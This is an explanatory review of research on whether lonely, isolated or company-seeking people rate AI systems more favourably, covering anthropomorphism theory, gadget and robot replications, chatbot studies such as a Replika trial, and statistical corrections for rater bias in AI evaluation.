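# Do Isolated Users Overrate AI, and How Should Evaluations Correct for It?

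## What counts as overrating an AI, and who counts as isolated

Human evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) asks people to judge what an AI system produces. Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but developers need people to report whether a reply felt kind. These people, called raters, may be paid annotators, volunteers in an experiment or ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. They differ in how much company they have, as well as in age, expertise and patience. Psychologists have argued since 2007 that people who lack human connection are more likely to see human qualities in nonhuman things. If this tendency also leads them to overestimate an AI's abilities, a pool with many lonely raters would score the AI too high, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the raters' lives would not know to correct the scores.

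Whether isolated users overrate AI is an empirical question, but testing it requires clearer terms. "Lonely", "isolated" and "impressed by AI" each cover several things that do not always occur together.

### How evaluators use human judgment

Evaluators collect human judgments in three main forms. An absolute score is a rating of one output or system on its own. A rater might give an answer 5 out of 7 for helpfulness, or estimate what share of a batch of answers is correct. In an AI-versus-human comparison, the rater judges an AI's work beside a person's, such as a chatbot's and a doctor's replies to a patient, sometimes without knowing which is which. In a pairwise preference, the rater chooses between two AI responses to the same request. Developers collect these choices as preference data, train a second model (a reward model) to predict which response people will prefer, and use its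 predictions to train the AI. A bias in favour of AI affects each form differently. It raises absolute scores directly. It skews AI-versus-human comparisons mainly when the rater knows or guesses which work is the AI's. In pairwise preferences, general goodwill toward AI cancels out because both responses come from an AI, so the bias matters only where it favours one kind of response over another. Any such bias can shape the trained AI, which people who never rated anything will then use.

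### Loneliness, social isolation and desire to connect

Loneliness is the distressing feeling that your relationships fall short of what you want. Social isolation is having few relationships or little contact with other people, whether or not you feel lonely. Desire to connect is wanting company, support or someone to talk to at the moment of asking.

A retired surveyor who lives alone, speaks to his brother once a month and likes it that way is socially isolated but not lonely, because his relationships match what he wants. If a researcher reaches him while he is busy in the garden, he has no particular desire to connect either. A student in a crowded shared house may be lonely without being isolated, because she has people around her all day but feels that none of them knows her. Someone with a good marriage and plenty of friends who is alone in a hotel after a bad day may badly want to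 talk to somebody, but only for that evening.

Isolation, loneliness and desire to connect make up a rater's social context, and they change at different speeds. A person's number of contacts may stay the same for years, while the wish for company can come and go within an hour. A study that records only who lives alone has a rough measure of isolation and nothing else, so it would group the contented surveyor with people in distress. Measuring loneliness requires its own scale, and measuring desire to connect requires a question at the time of rating.

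The momentary part of isolation is easy to neglect. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) offer a model of why people react so differently to chatbots, and observe that the same person's reactions also vary over time. They think recent dealings with other people, such as a rejection, probably alter how human a chatbot seems. They cite no study for this, but it is plausible enough that an evaluator should not treat social context as a fixed trait.

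### Competence, empathy and agency

Raters can also be favourable about different things. One rater may find a chatbot a very good listener but not trust it to do arithmetic. Perceived competence is how able a person thinks an AI is at a task, which may differ from its actual ability. Perceived empathy is how far a person feels an AI understands and cares about them. Perceived agency is how far a person thinks an AI can plan, choose and act for itself.

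Existing questionnaires measure some of these separately. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, catalogue the instruments researchers use on robots and other artificial agents. The widely used Godspeed questionnaire has subscales for perceived intelligence, likeability and anthropomorphism, among others. Another robot scale treats agency as a separate dimension, and a ten-item measure of reactions to AI agents scores helpfulness and empathy separately. Averaging such subscales into one "favourability" score loses the distinction an evaluator needs, since a high average could come entirely from warmth.

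Competence is the easiest of the three perceptions to check. The evaluator gives the AI questions with known answers, counts how many it gets right, and compares the count with what raters believed.

Evaluators can partly check whether an AI has agency by giving it a task with several steps and observing whether it makes a workable plan, recovers when a step fails and finishes without help. But some raters also use "agency" to mean that the AI wants things or that its choices are its own, and task scores can't determine whether either is true.

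Felt empathy is almost impossible to check, because a person who reports feeling understood is describing their own experience. Researchers can test narrower skills, such as whether the AI correctly names an emotion that the writer had separately reported. There is no agreed test for whether anything in the AI cares about the writer. A lonely person's high empathy rating is therefore not necessarily an error, but it becomes a problem when somebody treats it as evidence about something else, such as the quality of the AI's medical advice.

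### The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism

Research on anthropomorphism gives the main reason to expect social context to matter. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or consciousness, to something that is not human. Phillips and de Visser distinguish it from humanlikeness, which is a property of a design. In their example, a robot with humanlike eyes backs away when a person approaches. One observer may conclude that the robot is frightened and another that it is politely making room. The robot and its movement are the same in both cases, so the difference lies in what the observers attribute to it. Two raters who read the same chatbot reply can likewise attribute different traits to the chatbot.

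*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphise.

Elicited agent knowledge is what a person already knows and can readily apply. People know much more about being human than about being a dog or a piece of software, so they use their knowledge of humans when it comes easily to mind and seems to fit. A chatbot's fluent, first-person sentences make that knowledge seem to fit.

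Effectance motivation is the wish to deal effectively with one's surroundings. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the theory's originators, takes the term from the psychologist White, who used it in 1959 for the desire for control, predictability and understanding. Someone whose laptop keeps crashing may decide that it is in a bad mood. This is a poor explanation, but it gives them some basis for guessing what will happen next.

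Sociality motivation is the desire for contact with others. People who lack human connection may look for it elsewhere, and a machine makes better company if it seems somewhat human. This factor leads to the prediction that a lack of human connection increases anthropomorphism.

Whom to count as isolated depends partly on how the prediction is worded. Epley and colleagues refer to people "lacking a sense of social connection to other humans". Fabes and colleagues restate the theory without "a sense of", referring to people who lack social connection. Under the original wording, someone who is isolated but content should be no more inclined than anyone else to humanise a chatbot, but under the restatement he might be. The original wording therefore suggests that loneliness is the better measure and social isolation a rough proxy for it. Because the factor is a motive, desire to connect is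 arguably an even better measure.

The prediction also doesn't answer the evaluator's question, because it concerns human traits rather than competence at a task. Lonely raters would overrate an AI's accuracy by this route only if seeing the AI as humanlike also raised their opinion of its accuracy. It could instead lower their opinion, since humans forget things and make arithmetic mistakes.

Sociality motivation is also not the only factor. Phillips and de Visser suggest that people may attribute more human qualities to humanlike robots in early encounters, and that exposure and a better understanding of how the robots work may later temper this. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every day could know its failings better than an occasional user does. That person's wish for company would push toward anthropomorphism, while their experience would push against it. The theory predicts the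 direction of each factor's effect, but not the size of their combined effect.

### Overrating as a difference from measured performance

Overrating is giving an AI a higher score than its measured performance on the same material warrants. For a group of raters it is a subtraction:

overrating = mean rating − measured performance

Subtracting the AI's measured performance from the group's rating gives a positive result if the group overrates the AI and a negative one if the group underrates it. Both quantities must use the same units, since 85% correct can't be subtracted from a helpfulness score of 5 out of 7. The cleanest design therefore asks raters to estimate the percentage of answers that are correct.

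Suppose lonely raters estimate that 78% of an AI's answers are correct and other raters estimate 74%. What this gap of 4 percentage points means depends on how many answers are actually correct.

| Answers actually correct | Error of lonely raters (estimate: 78%) | Error of other raters (estimate: 74%) | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +8 points | +4 points | Other raters |
| 76% | +2 points | −2 points | Neither |
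| 85% | −7 points | −11 points | Lonely raters |

If 70% are correct, both groups overrate the AI, and the lonely raters overrate it more. If 85% are correct, both groups underrate it, and the lonely raters are more accurate. If P is the AI's measured performance, the difference between the two groups' errors is (78 − P) − (74 − P), which equals 4 whatever P is. A study that compares lonely raters with other raters without measuring how well the AI did can therefore show that the groups differ, but not which of them is wrong.

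An evaluator who assumed that the lonely raters must be the biased ones might lower their 78% to 74%. If the true figure were 70%, this would cut the error from 8 points to 4, but if it were 85%, the error would grow from 7 points to 11. Fabes and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Riley's distinction, from research on automation, between misuse, where people rely on a system beyond its competence, and disuse, where they reject a system that could have helped them. These are behaviours rather than judgments like overrating and underrating, but a wrong correction to the ratings could encourage either one.

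The definition also specifies "on the same material" because P drops out of the comparison only if both groups judged the same outputs. Fabes and colleagues stress that chatbots with memory adapt to their users, so the same person faces a meaningfully different chatbot at interaction 500 than at interaction 10. If lonely people used their chatbots more, they might rate them more highly because those chatbots had come to serve them better, in which case the higher ratings would be accurate. To compare raters, the evaluator has to show everyone the same outputs or measure performance separately for each group.

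### Current performance as the yardstick

Performance measurements also have to be up to date. An evaluator with an outdated idea of what AI can do will think accurate raters are overrating it.

A recent example comes from medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates AI models to work through a diagnosis. Researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes how they turned each case into a step-by-step encounter. The AI or physician chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model releases the requested information. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case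 Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them.

A lonely rater might guess that the system solves 60% of such cases, while another rater guesses 40%. The true figure is 83%, so both guesses are too low, the lonely rater's by 23 points and the other's by 43. But someone with an outdated picture of medical AI would think the lonely rater was overrating the system.

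The 83% figure applies only to that system on those cases, not to whatever chatbot a rater has on their phone. The physicians worked alone, without specialist teams, and the simulation did not measure patient outcomes. Measured accuracy also depends on the form of the test and the software around the model. Dominic King of Microsoft AI remarked in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, that AI has become very good at getting full marks on the multiple-choice questions that earlier comparisons with doctors usually relied on. In the 2025 paper, adding MAI-DxO to models from several providers raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. To find out whether raters overrate an AI, an evaluator therefore has to measure the version those raters used on the task they judged.

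## What studies of gadgets and robots lead us to expect

Psychologists have tested the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism since 2008, using alarm clocks, pets, gods and robots. Some studies found that lonelier people saw these things as more humanlike, some found no relationship, and a few found the reverse. Hardly any measured whether people thought a machine was good at its job. An evaluator can still use the studies to estimate roughly how much loneliness changes ratings of human-likeness, and under what conditions.

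### The first experiments

In Study 1 of *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008), participants filled in a three-item loneliness scale and then rated gadgets on human qualities such as free will. Lonelier participants rated the gadgets as more human.

Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural* describes how the researchers tried to make people feel lonely in the other two studies. In Study 2, participants completed a personality questionnaire, and the researchers told them a computer would use it to predict their future. Half then read that they would be lonely later in life, and the other half read that they would always have close connections. Those who read that they would be lonely reported stronger belief in ghosts, angels, the devil, miracles, curses and God.

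In Study 3, undergraduates watched a clip from one of three films: *Cast Away*, about a man alone on a remote island; *The Silence of the Lambs*, to frighten them; or a sports comedy, as a control. Everyone then chose three traits to describe a pet they knew well. The *Cast Away* group chose more traits like "thoughtful" and "sympathetic" and fewer like "aggressive" and "energetic" than the other two groups. Since the frightened students did not do the same, the researchers thought that loneliness, and not just a bad mood, explained the difference.

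Inducing loneliness can show that it causes something, which a correlation can't. But these two experiments measured belief in the supernatural and descriptions of pets. The paper's only evidence about machines was the correlation in Study 1, and it came from very few people. John Protzko, who reviewed the plan for a later replication, gives the sample as 20 in comments published with Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?*

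The experiment on supernatural belief has not held up well either. The Open Science Collaboration, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, reran it with 78 people and reported the result in 2015. According to a review posted by Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that assesses research plans before data collection, the attempt found insufficient evidence that social disconnection strengthened belief.

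### Two replications that disagree

*Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci, 2016) repeated the gadget study online with 178 people and added an experiment. The Association for Psychological Science describes the procedure in *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*. Some participants thought of someone important to them whom they could trust. They listed six of that person's traits, pictured being together, and wrote a few sentences about how it felt. The others did the same for an acquaintance. Everyone then read descriptions of four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand when it rings, and rated them.

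Lonelier participants again rated the gadgets as more human. Participants who had thought about a close relationship anthropomorphised less than those who had thought about an acquaintance, which suggests that the need to belong has a causal effect. But attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. People high in attachment anxiety want closeness intensely, fear abandonment, and watch for signs of rejection. *An examination of dispositional social needs, agent knowledge, and two dimensions* cites later work by Kwok and colleagues that also links an anxious attachment style to anthropomorphism. An evaluation that measures only raters' loneliness might therefore miss someone who has a partner and a busy social life but is very anxious about losing both.

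*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, run as a Registered Report. In this format, reviewers approve the hypotheses and analysis before the researchers collect data, so the researchers can't quietly choose whichever analysis gives the best result. The team recruited Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 885 after exclusions. They compared people's loneliness with their ratings of gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, and found "weak-to-no empirical support" for the original link. Chambers, who handled the review, called the findings broadly a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (2024).

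How much weight each study deserves depends partly on how small a correlation it could detect. For a sample of n people, the smallest true correlation that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

r = tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3))

The formula uses Fisher's transformation, which puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, the extra needed for 80% power. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, converts the result back into a correlation. Replacing 2.80 with 1.96 gives the smallest sample correlation that would be significant.

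| Study | n | Smallest true correlation detectable with 80% power | Smallest observed correlation that is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epley, Akalis and colleagues, Study 1 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Bartz and colleagues | 178 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 885 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

With 20 people, the 2008 gadget study could find a significant correlation only if it was 0.44 or higher. If the true correlation were 0.2, a sample that small would produce a significant result only when chance more than doubled the estimate. Xiao and colleagues had this kind of inflation in mind when they planned for about 1,000 participants, and they told their reviewers that published effect sizes are generally too large.

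Low statistical power can't explain why Xiao and colleagues failed to find the link. If loneliness had correlated at 0.21 with their measures, a sample of 885 would almost certainly have shown it. Either the earlier correlations were too high or something was wrong with the measures.

Some evidence suggests that the measures were at fault. In their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, the replicators mention "floor responses", meaning that answers clustered at the bottom of the scale. This can hide differences, because a person slightly more inclined than average to humanise an alarm clock may still tick the lowest box. Bartz's participants seem to have given higher ratings. Tchalova told Vice, in *lonely people are more likely to see objects as humanlike*, that only 13% of them thought the gadgets had no human characteristics.

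Despite the floor effect, Xiao and colleagues also found that people anthropomorphised gadgets less when they thought they could control them, as the three-factor theory predicts for effectance motivation. The gadget ratings therefore varied enough to show this relationship, but they did not show a robust one with loneliness.

The replicators also complained that several measures meant to capture anthropomorphism barely correlated with each other. Someone who thinks a cat is considerate won't necessarily think an alarm clock has intentions. Even within one questionnaire, the choice of items can change the result. In adult data from *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* (2024), loneliness correlated 0.22 with anthropomorphism in the present, −0.01 with anthropomorphism in childhood, and 0.08 with the full questionnaire, which combines the two.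 Reporting only the total would have hidden the modest support that the present-day items gave the theory.

### Robots instead of gadgets

Robots are a closer match for AI than alarm clocks, since many of them speak or respond to people. Early results favoured the theory. *How do Lonely, Young Adults Perceive Interactive Technologies With Varying Human-Likeness?* (Horstmann and Boußard, 2024) cites Eyssel and Reich's (2013) study of reactions to a robot called FloBi as evidence that people humanise technology more when they feel lonely. It also cites Li, Yu and Peng (2020), who induced loneliness in participants. This temporary loneliness seemed to make people rate a machine as warmer, friendlier and more sociable.

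In another study that year, Li, Xu, Yu and Peng found the opposite for trait loneliness, the kind that lasts. Lonelier people anthropomorphised a social robot less and were less willing to accept it. According to *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (Jung and Hahn, 2023), Li's team proposed that people who are lonely by disposition tend to see their social surroundings as threatening, so the robot may have unsettled them. *Lonely human and dominant robot* (Yu and Fan, 2024) likewise found across six studies that lonelier people were generally less favourable toward companion robots.

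Jung and Hahn suspected that the robot's appearance might explain the conflict. They recruited 137 people, mostly through Korean universities, and measured their loneliness. Each participant then watched a roughly 90-second video of one of three robots responding to a person. NAO, a humanoid, spoke and gestured. AIBO, a robot dog, barked and wagged its tail. The third, a machine-like robot, beeped and flashed a light. Participants rated the robot's ability to feel things ("experience") and to act intentionally ("agency").

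For the humanoid robot NAO, loneliness did not significantly predict either rating. The standardised slope for experience was 0.20 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.59), meaning that a person one standard deviation lonelier gave a rating 0.20 standard deviations higher on average. For the robot dog AIBO, the slope was 0.50 lower, or about −0.30, and the difference between the two slopes was significant. Lonelier viewers may therefore have seen a little more feeling in NAO and a little less in AIBO, and averaging across the robots would have hidden both tendencies.

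Experiments that manipulate people's sense of connection are just as hard to reconcile with the theory. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) reports three studies that Jianning Dang and Li Liu ran in China. In the first, 299 adults were split into a group that thought about times they had felt connected to others, a group that thought about times they had felt disconnected, and a control group. All of them watched a short video of a man knocking over a robot and rated whether the robot could think, feel pain or have free will. The connected group gave the highest ratings, and the disconnected group's ratings were about level with the control group's. If a lack of connection drives anthropomorphism, the disconnected group's ratings should have been the highest.

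Dang and Liu's explanation was that people who feel connected take more interest in social contact generally, including with robots. Their second study, with 200 adults, used pictures and descriptions of a receptionist robot and a companion robot. The results were consistent with feeling connected increasing interest in interacting with robots, and that interest increasing anthropomorphism. In the third study, they gave false feedback about participants' interest in robots. Participants led toward high interest attributed more human properties to both robots.

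This result makes it harder to treat desire to connect as a stand-in for loneliness. People who wanted to engage with the robots did tend to humanise them, but here they were people who felt well connected. The result also conflicts with Bartz's experiment. Both teams reminded people of good relationships, which reduced anthropomorphism of gadgets in Bartz's experiment but increased anthropomorphism of robots in Dang and Liu's studies. One possible reason is that the video in Dang and Liu's first study showed a robot being knocked over. People who had just been thinking about others they cared for may have felt sorry for it, and their answers to a question about pain would reflect that sympathy. The second study had no such scene, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

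Social exclusion, a harsher manipulation, also did not produce the predicted effect. *Loneliness enhances the willingness to engage in interactions with robots* describes an online experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic in which 143 people experienced exclusion, inclusion or a control condition. Exclusion did not affect how much mind or warmth they attributed to a robot, or how willing they were to confide in it.

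### Why the results conflict

Evaluators cannot predict whether loneliness will raise or lower ratings just from knowing whether it is lasting or induced. The two studies by Li's team suggest that passing loneliness raises anthropomorphism and lasting loneliness lowers it, but other studies do not fit this pattern. Epley's Study 1 and Bartz's replication measured the loneliness that participants already had and found more anthropomorphism among lonelier participants. The exclusion experiment and Dang and Liu's first study induced a sense of disconnection and found no increase.

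Distrust could explain why the negative results come from robots and not from gadgets. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) notes that loneliness is associated with vigilance toward social threats and with distrust and withdrawal in face-to-face interactions. A robot that looks at people and talks might seem capable of rejecting them, whereas an alarm clock wouldn't. Lonely people might therefore want a robot as a substitute for company but also fear another rejection. Jung and Hahn's data don't fit this account well, because the lower slope was for the robot dog, and a small dog wagging its tail is unlikely to seem threatening.

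The kind of loneliness may matter too. *Social Versus Emotional Loneliness* tries to reconcile the mixed findings by separating social loneliness, the lack of a wider social circle, from emotional loneliness, the lack of intimacy. Across four studies, emotionally lonely consumers responded less favourably to humanlike service robots than socially lonely consumers did. The researchers attribute this to rumination, because a robot that resembles a companion reminds people of the closeness they are missing. The difference shrank when the researchers presented the robot as an assistant. Many AI evaluations also present the system as an assistant, so this reaction should matter much less in evaluations of coding help than in evaluations of companion chatbots. A single loneliness score would combine the two groups, and their reactions might cancel out.

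Culture may well account for some of the variation, since the samples come from several countries and people in different places may be used to different robots. But it can't account for the sharpest disagreements. Epley's team worked in Chicago, Xiao's participants were also in the United States, and both studies used the same gadgets. Three researchers worked on both of the 2020 studies that point in opposite directions. To isolate the effect of culture, a researcher would need to show the same robot to people in different countries, ask the same questions, and check that the translated loneliness scale works equally well in each place.

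Xiao and colleagues may have used gadgets that were too old. They kept the 2008 items but collected their data after December 2022, when an alarm clock on wheels was no longer much of a novelty. They accept that this might have contributed to the failure to replicate, but point out that critics can blame outdated materials if replicators keep them, and can say the study is no longer a replication if replicators change them. This is a fair defense of the study as a test of the original claim, but it doesn't make alarm clocks a good guide to chatbots. A chatbot answers in full sentences and may ask how your day went, so people are less likely to rate its human-likeness at the bottom of the scale, and a relationship with loneliness would be easier to detect.

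Another possibility is that loneliness matters more when people meet the machine in person. Jung and Hahn's participants only watched a video, and Dang and Liu's saw a short video or pictures and descriptions. Hedrih cautions that people who interacted with real robots might respond differently. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to watch a robot on video or meet it in person, then comparing how strongly loneliness predicts the ratings in each group.

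Studies of live interaction with machines have had mixed results. *The Godspeed Questionnaire Series in the Assessment of the Social Robot TIAGo* compared older people living in long-term care with others living in the community. Those in care rated the robot higher on likeability and perceived safety, which the researchers suggest may be due to a need for contact. But where someone lives is a crude proxy for loneliness, and care residents also differ from other older people in health and routine. Horstmann and Boußard did not find higher ratings among lonelier young adults.

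If contact does matter, loneliness might affect scores from live conversations but barely change scores from transcripts. A rater who reads a finished transcript is much like someone watching a robot on video, while one who talks to the chatbot for twenty minutes is closer to someone who has met the robot. Finding no bias in one kind of score would therefore not rule it out in the other.

### From human-likeness to competence

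Even the more favourable findings imply a fairly small shift in an average score. If the true correlation between loneliness and perceived human-likeness were 0.21, the smallest that Bartz's sample could reliably detect, a rater one standard deviation lonelier than average would give a score 0.21 standard deviations higher. In Jung and Hahn's data, perceived experience had a standard deviation of about 1 point on a seven-point scale, so that rater would score the robot roughly 0.2 points higher.

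The effect on the average rating depends on how much lonelier the raters are, as a group, than the public. If they were half a standard deviation lonelier, a correlation of 0.21 would raise the average by about 0.1 points. A correlation of 0.09, the smallest that Xiao's sample could reliably detect, would raise it by less than 0.05. Users of a companion app might be much lonelier than the public. If they were one and a half standard deviations lonelier, a correlation of 0.21 would raise the average by about 0.3 points. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for chatbots, and they assume that a lonelier pool differs from the public in no other relevant way.

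These studies also measured the wrong outcome for most evaluations. Participants judged whether a machine had free will, could feel pain or seemed warm, not how well it performed tasks. No study recorded how many problems a machine solved and asked lonely and non-lonely people to estimate that number.

*Robocalypse?* (2021), a study of attitudes toward autonomous robots, found in exploratory analyses that lonelier participants had more affective trust in the robot but no more cognitive trust. The researchers interpret this to mean that loneliness made people more confident of the robot's goodwill but did not change their confidence in its functioning. Evaluators would hope for this split, but it is weak evidence because the trust scales had poor internal consistency and the discussion at one point swaps the two labels.

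Horstmann and Boußard come closest to measuring perceived competence. Their 101 participants, aged 18 to 35, talked for about ten minutes with either a NAO robot or the voice assistant Alexa about hobbies, hopes for the future, and happy and sad experiences. An experimenter in the next room secretly chose the device's replies. Participants then rated the device on six competence items, such as "professional" versus "amateur".

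The researchers expected momentary loneliness to raise these ratings and general loneliness to lower them, but neither effect was significant. The standardised slopes for competence were −0.11 for momentary loneliness and −0.12 for general loneliness. The negative trend for general loneliness was somewhat stronger for sociability, at −0.21, and just missed significance.

The null result alone is weak evidence. Missing answers reduced the analysis of general loneliness to 87 people, which is enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.30 or more. Few participants felt lonely at the time, perhaps because they answered that question after the conversation had cheered them up. The range of plausible effects is more useful. For each extra point on the seven-point general loneliness scale, competence ratings fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08. This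 gives an approximate 95% interval from a drop of 0.25 points to a rise of 0.07. If lonelier participants did rate the machine as more competent, the difference was slight. But participants were judging how competent the machine seemed in a chat about their own lives, and a human was choosing its replies.

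## What happens when lonely people rate chatbots

Several recent studies have used chatbots or similar AI characters instead of gadgets and robots. They measured people's loneliness and how much mind, human-likeness or care people saw in the AI. Lonelier people tended to give slightly higher ratings than others did, or no higher. Wanting company at the time may affect ratings more than loneliness does, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one study of 78 chatbot users.

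### Three weeks with Replika

For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. They randomly assigned each person either to chat by text with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Everyone was supposed to do their activity for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days and send time-stamped screenshots as proof. In all, 155 people finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the word-game group.

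On day 1, before participants knew which activity they would get, they filled in a 20-item loneliness scale with statements such as "I have nobody to talk to". They also rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted or needed company, support and someone to talk to "right now". On days 7, 14 and 21 they rated Replika or the word games on 22 items about feelings, consciousness, agency and human likeness, which the researchers averaged into one anthropomorphism score. The researchers had preregistered two predictions, that lonelier people would anthropomorphise the chatbot more and that people with a stronger desire to connect would too.

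They tested both with Spearman's ρ, a correlation that compares people's rank order on two measures.

| Measure on day 1 | Correlation with anthropomorphism of Replika | Correlation with anthropomorphism of word games |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Desire to connect | 0.40 | 0.07 |

People with a stronger desire to connect anthropomorphized the chatbot more (p < 0.01), but loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism (p = 0.83). The correlation between desire to connect and anthropomorphism was 0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21.

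The word games help to rule out the possibility that the correlation arose because some people agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire. Such people would say that they want company and also that Replika is conscious, which would produce a correlation even if the two were unrelated. But they would presumably say that Wordle is conscious too, and among the word-game players the correlation was only 0.07. The difference between 0.40 and 0.07 is about 2.2 standard errors using Fisher's transformation (p ≈ 0.03), so it is probably not just chance. Ratings of the word games may have clustered near the bottom of the scale, though, which would weaken any correlation in that group.

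Participants were randomly assigned to chat or play, but not to be lonely or to want company, so the results for those two predictions are still correlational. People who wanted company on day 1 may also have been in a worse mood or had a higher opinion of AI, and either could have raised their ratings.

Guingrich and Graziano explored this by putting 29 measures from day 1 into two regression models. The first kept 20 predictors and explained 75% of the variation in anthropomorphism, but with only 78 people, a model that large will fit a good deal of noise. The second used LASSO, which shrinks weak predictors toward zero, and kept six. Five were attitudes to AI or beliefs about it. The sixth was desire to connect, with a coefficient of 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a positive personal attitude to AI. The coefficients aren't directly comparable because the scales differ, but a person's existing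 opinion of AI seems to matter at least as much as their wish for company.

The sample was also small. By the formula applied earlier to the gadget studies, a study of 78 people can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.31. The approximate 95% interval for the loneliness correlation is −0.19 to 0.25, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. The interval for desire to connect is 0.19 to 0.57, so the true correlation could be half the reported one.

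### Wanting company and being lonely

Guingrich and Graziano think the loneliness scale measures whether people lack connection, but not whether they are motivated to seek it. Their three questions about wanting company capture both the need and the motivation. Christoforakos and Diefenbach (2022) found a similar pattern with smartphones in *Technology as a Social Companion*. In their first experiment, with 159 people, those who were more willing to socialise also saw the phone as more humanlike.

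This account doesn't easily explain why people's day 1 answers about what they wanted "right now" predicted ratings three weeks later about as well as ratings one week later. If the answers reflected only a passing wish for company, they should predict later ratings less well. The questions may also measure a lasting tendency to want company, or people who wanted company on day 1 may have formed an early impression of Replika that stuck. Guingrich and Graziano asked the questions in all four surveys and made their data public, so someone could check whether the same person's ratings rise in weeks when that person wants company more. If they don't, an evaluator gains little by asking the questions at every rating session.

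### Other ratings of mind and human-likeness

A much larger sample comes from Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, who surveyed 1,379 students in China. Lonelier students attributed slightly more mind to chatbots (r = 0.10). However, loneliness correlated 0.66 with depression, and depressed students also attributed more mind to chatbots (r = 0.24). The correlation between loneliness and mind perception with depression held constant is

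(0.104 − 0.658 × 0.243) / √((1 − 0.658²)(1 − 0.243²)) ≈ −0.08

Holding depression constant turns the small positive link into a small negative one, −0.08. If loneliness contributes to depression, this adjustment also removes part of loneliness's own effect, so −0.08 may not be the right estimate. Still, an evaluator who finds that lonely raters are generous may be seeing an effect of low mood rather than loneliness.

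*Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* reports stronger associations. In this survey, 372 Chinese adults aged 65 and over watched six one-minute videos about the family life of an AI-generated character called Jianguo, who ended each video by recommending tea or nail clippers. Lonelier viewers felt more strongly that Jianguo was present with them (standardised slope 0.25) and felt more empathy for him (0.28), which is different from perceiving him as empathetic. Loneliness also correlated 0.24 with ratings of his human likeness, such as whether he seemed alive.

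These figures are probably too high. Loneliness also correlated 0.64 with feeling similar to the character and 0.59 with intending to buy the nail clippers he recommended, and there is no obvious reason why lonely people would want nail clippers that much more. People who tick "agree" to every question would produce this pattern, along with the high average loneliness score of 3.94 out of 5. The survey had no equivalent of the word games to detect such respondents.

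| Study | People | What they rated | Correlation with loneliness | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 78 | Replika's human qualities | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 |
| Lai and colleagues | 1,379 | Chatbots' minds | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| *Older adults’ social responses* | 372 | A video character's human likeness | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.34 |

A true correlation of about 0.15 would fall within all three intervals, so the null result in the Replika study and the positive results in the surveys need not conflict. However, 0.15 isn't an estimate of any particular effect, because the three studies covered different people and different questions.

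The AI's wording may also affect how socially excluded people see it. *Emotional expression of AI can reduce effect of social exclusion* describes an experiment in which 120 people responded to a fictitious conversation with an AI. The researchers randomly gave 53 of them a version in which the AI used emotional words and the other 67 a version without any. They measured social exclusion with a questionnaire rather than inducing it. People who scored higher on exclusion anthropomorphised the AI more, but only in the version without emotional words. The researchers tentatively explain this as "social snacking", in which warm replies briefly satisfy the desire for contact, so an excluded person has less need to see the AI as human.

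If that is right, social context would bias ratings of a plain-spoken assistant more than ratings of an affectionate companion, the opposite of what most people would guess. But the result needs to be replicated first, because detecting a difference between two slopes takes far more people than detecting a single correlation, and 120 people is a small sample even for a single correlation.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs and a museum. Their 46 participants each chatted for 15 minutes with a Replika character called Jackie. Half had first read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and the other half that Jackie was an engineered program with neither. The first group gave higher ratings of Jackie's potential to be in tune with them as a companion (p = 0.04), but not of Jackie's potential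 to inspire or improve them.

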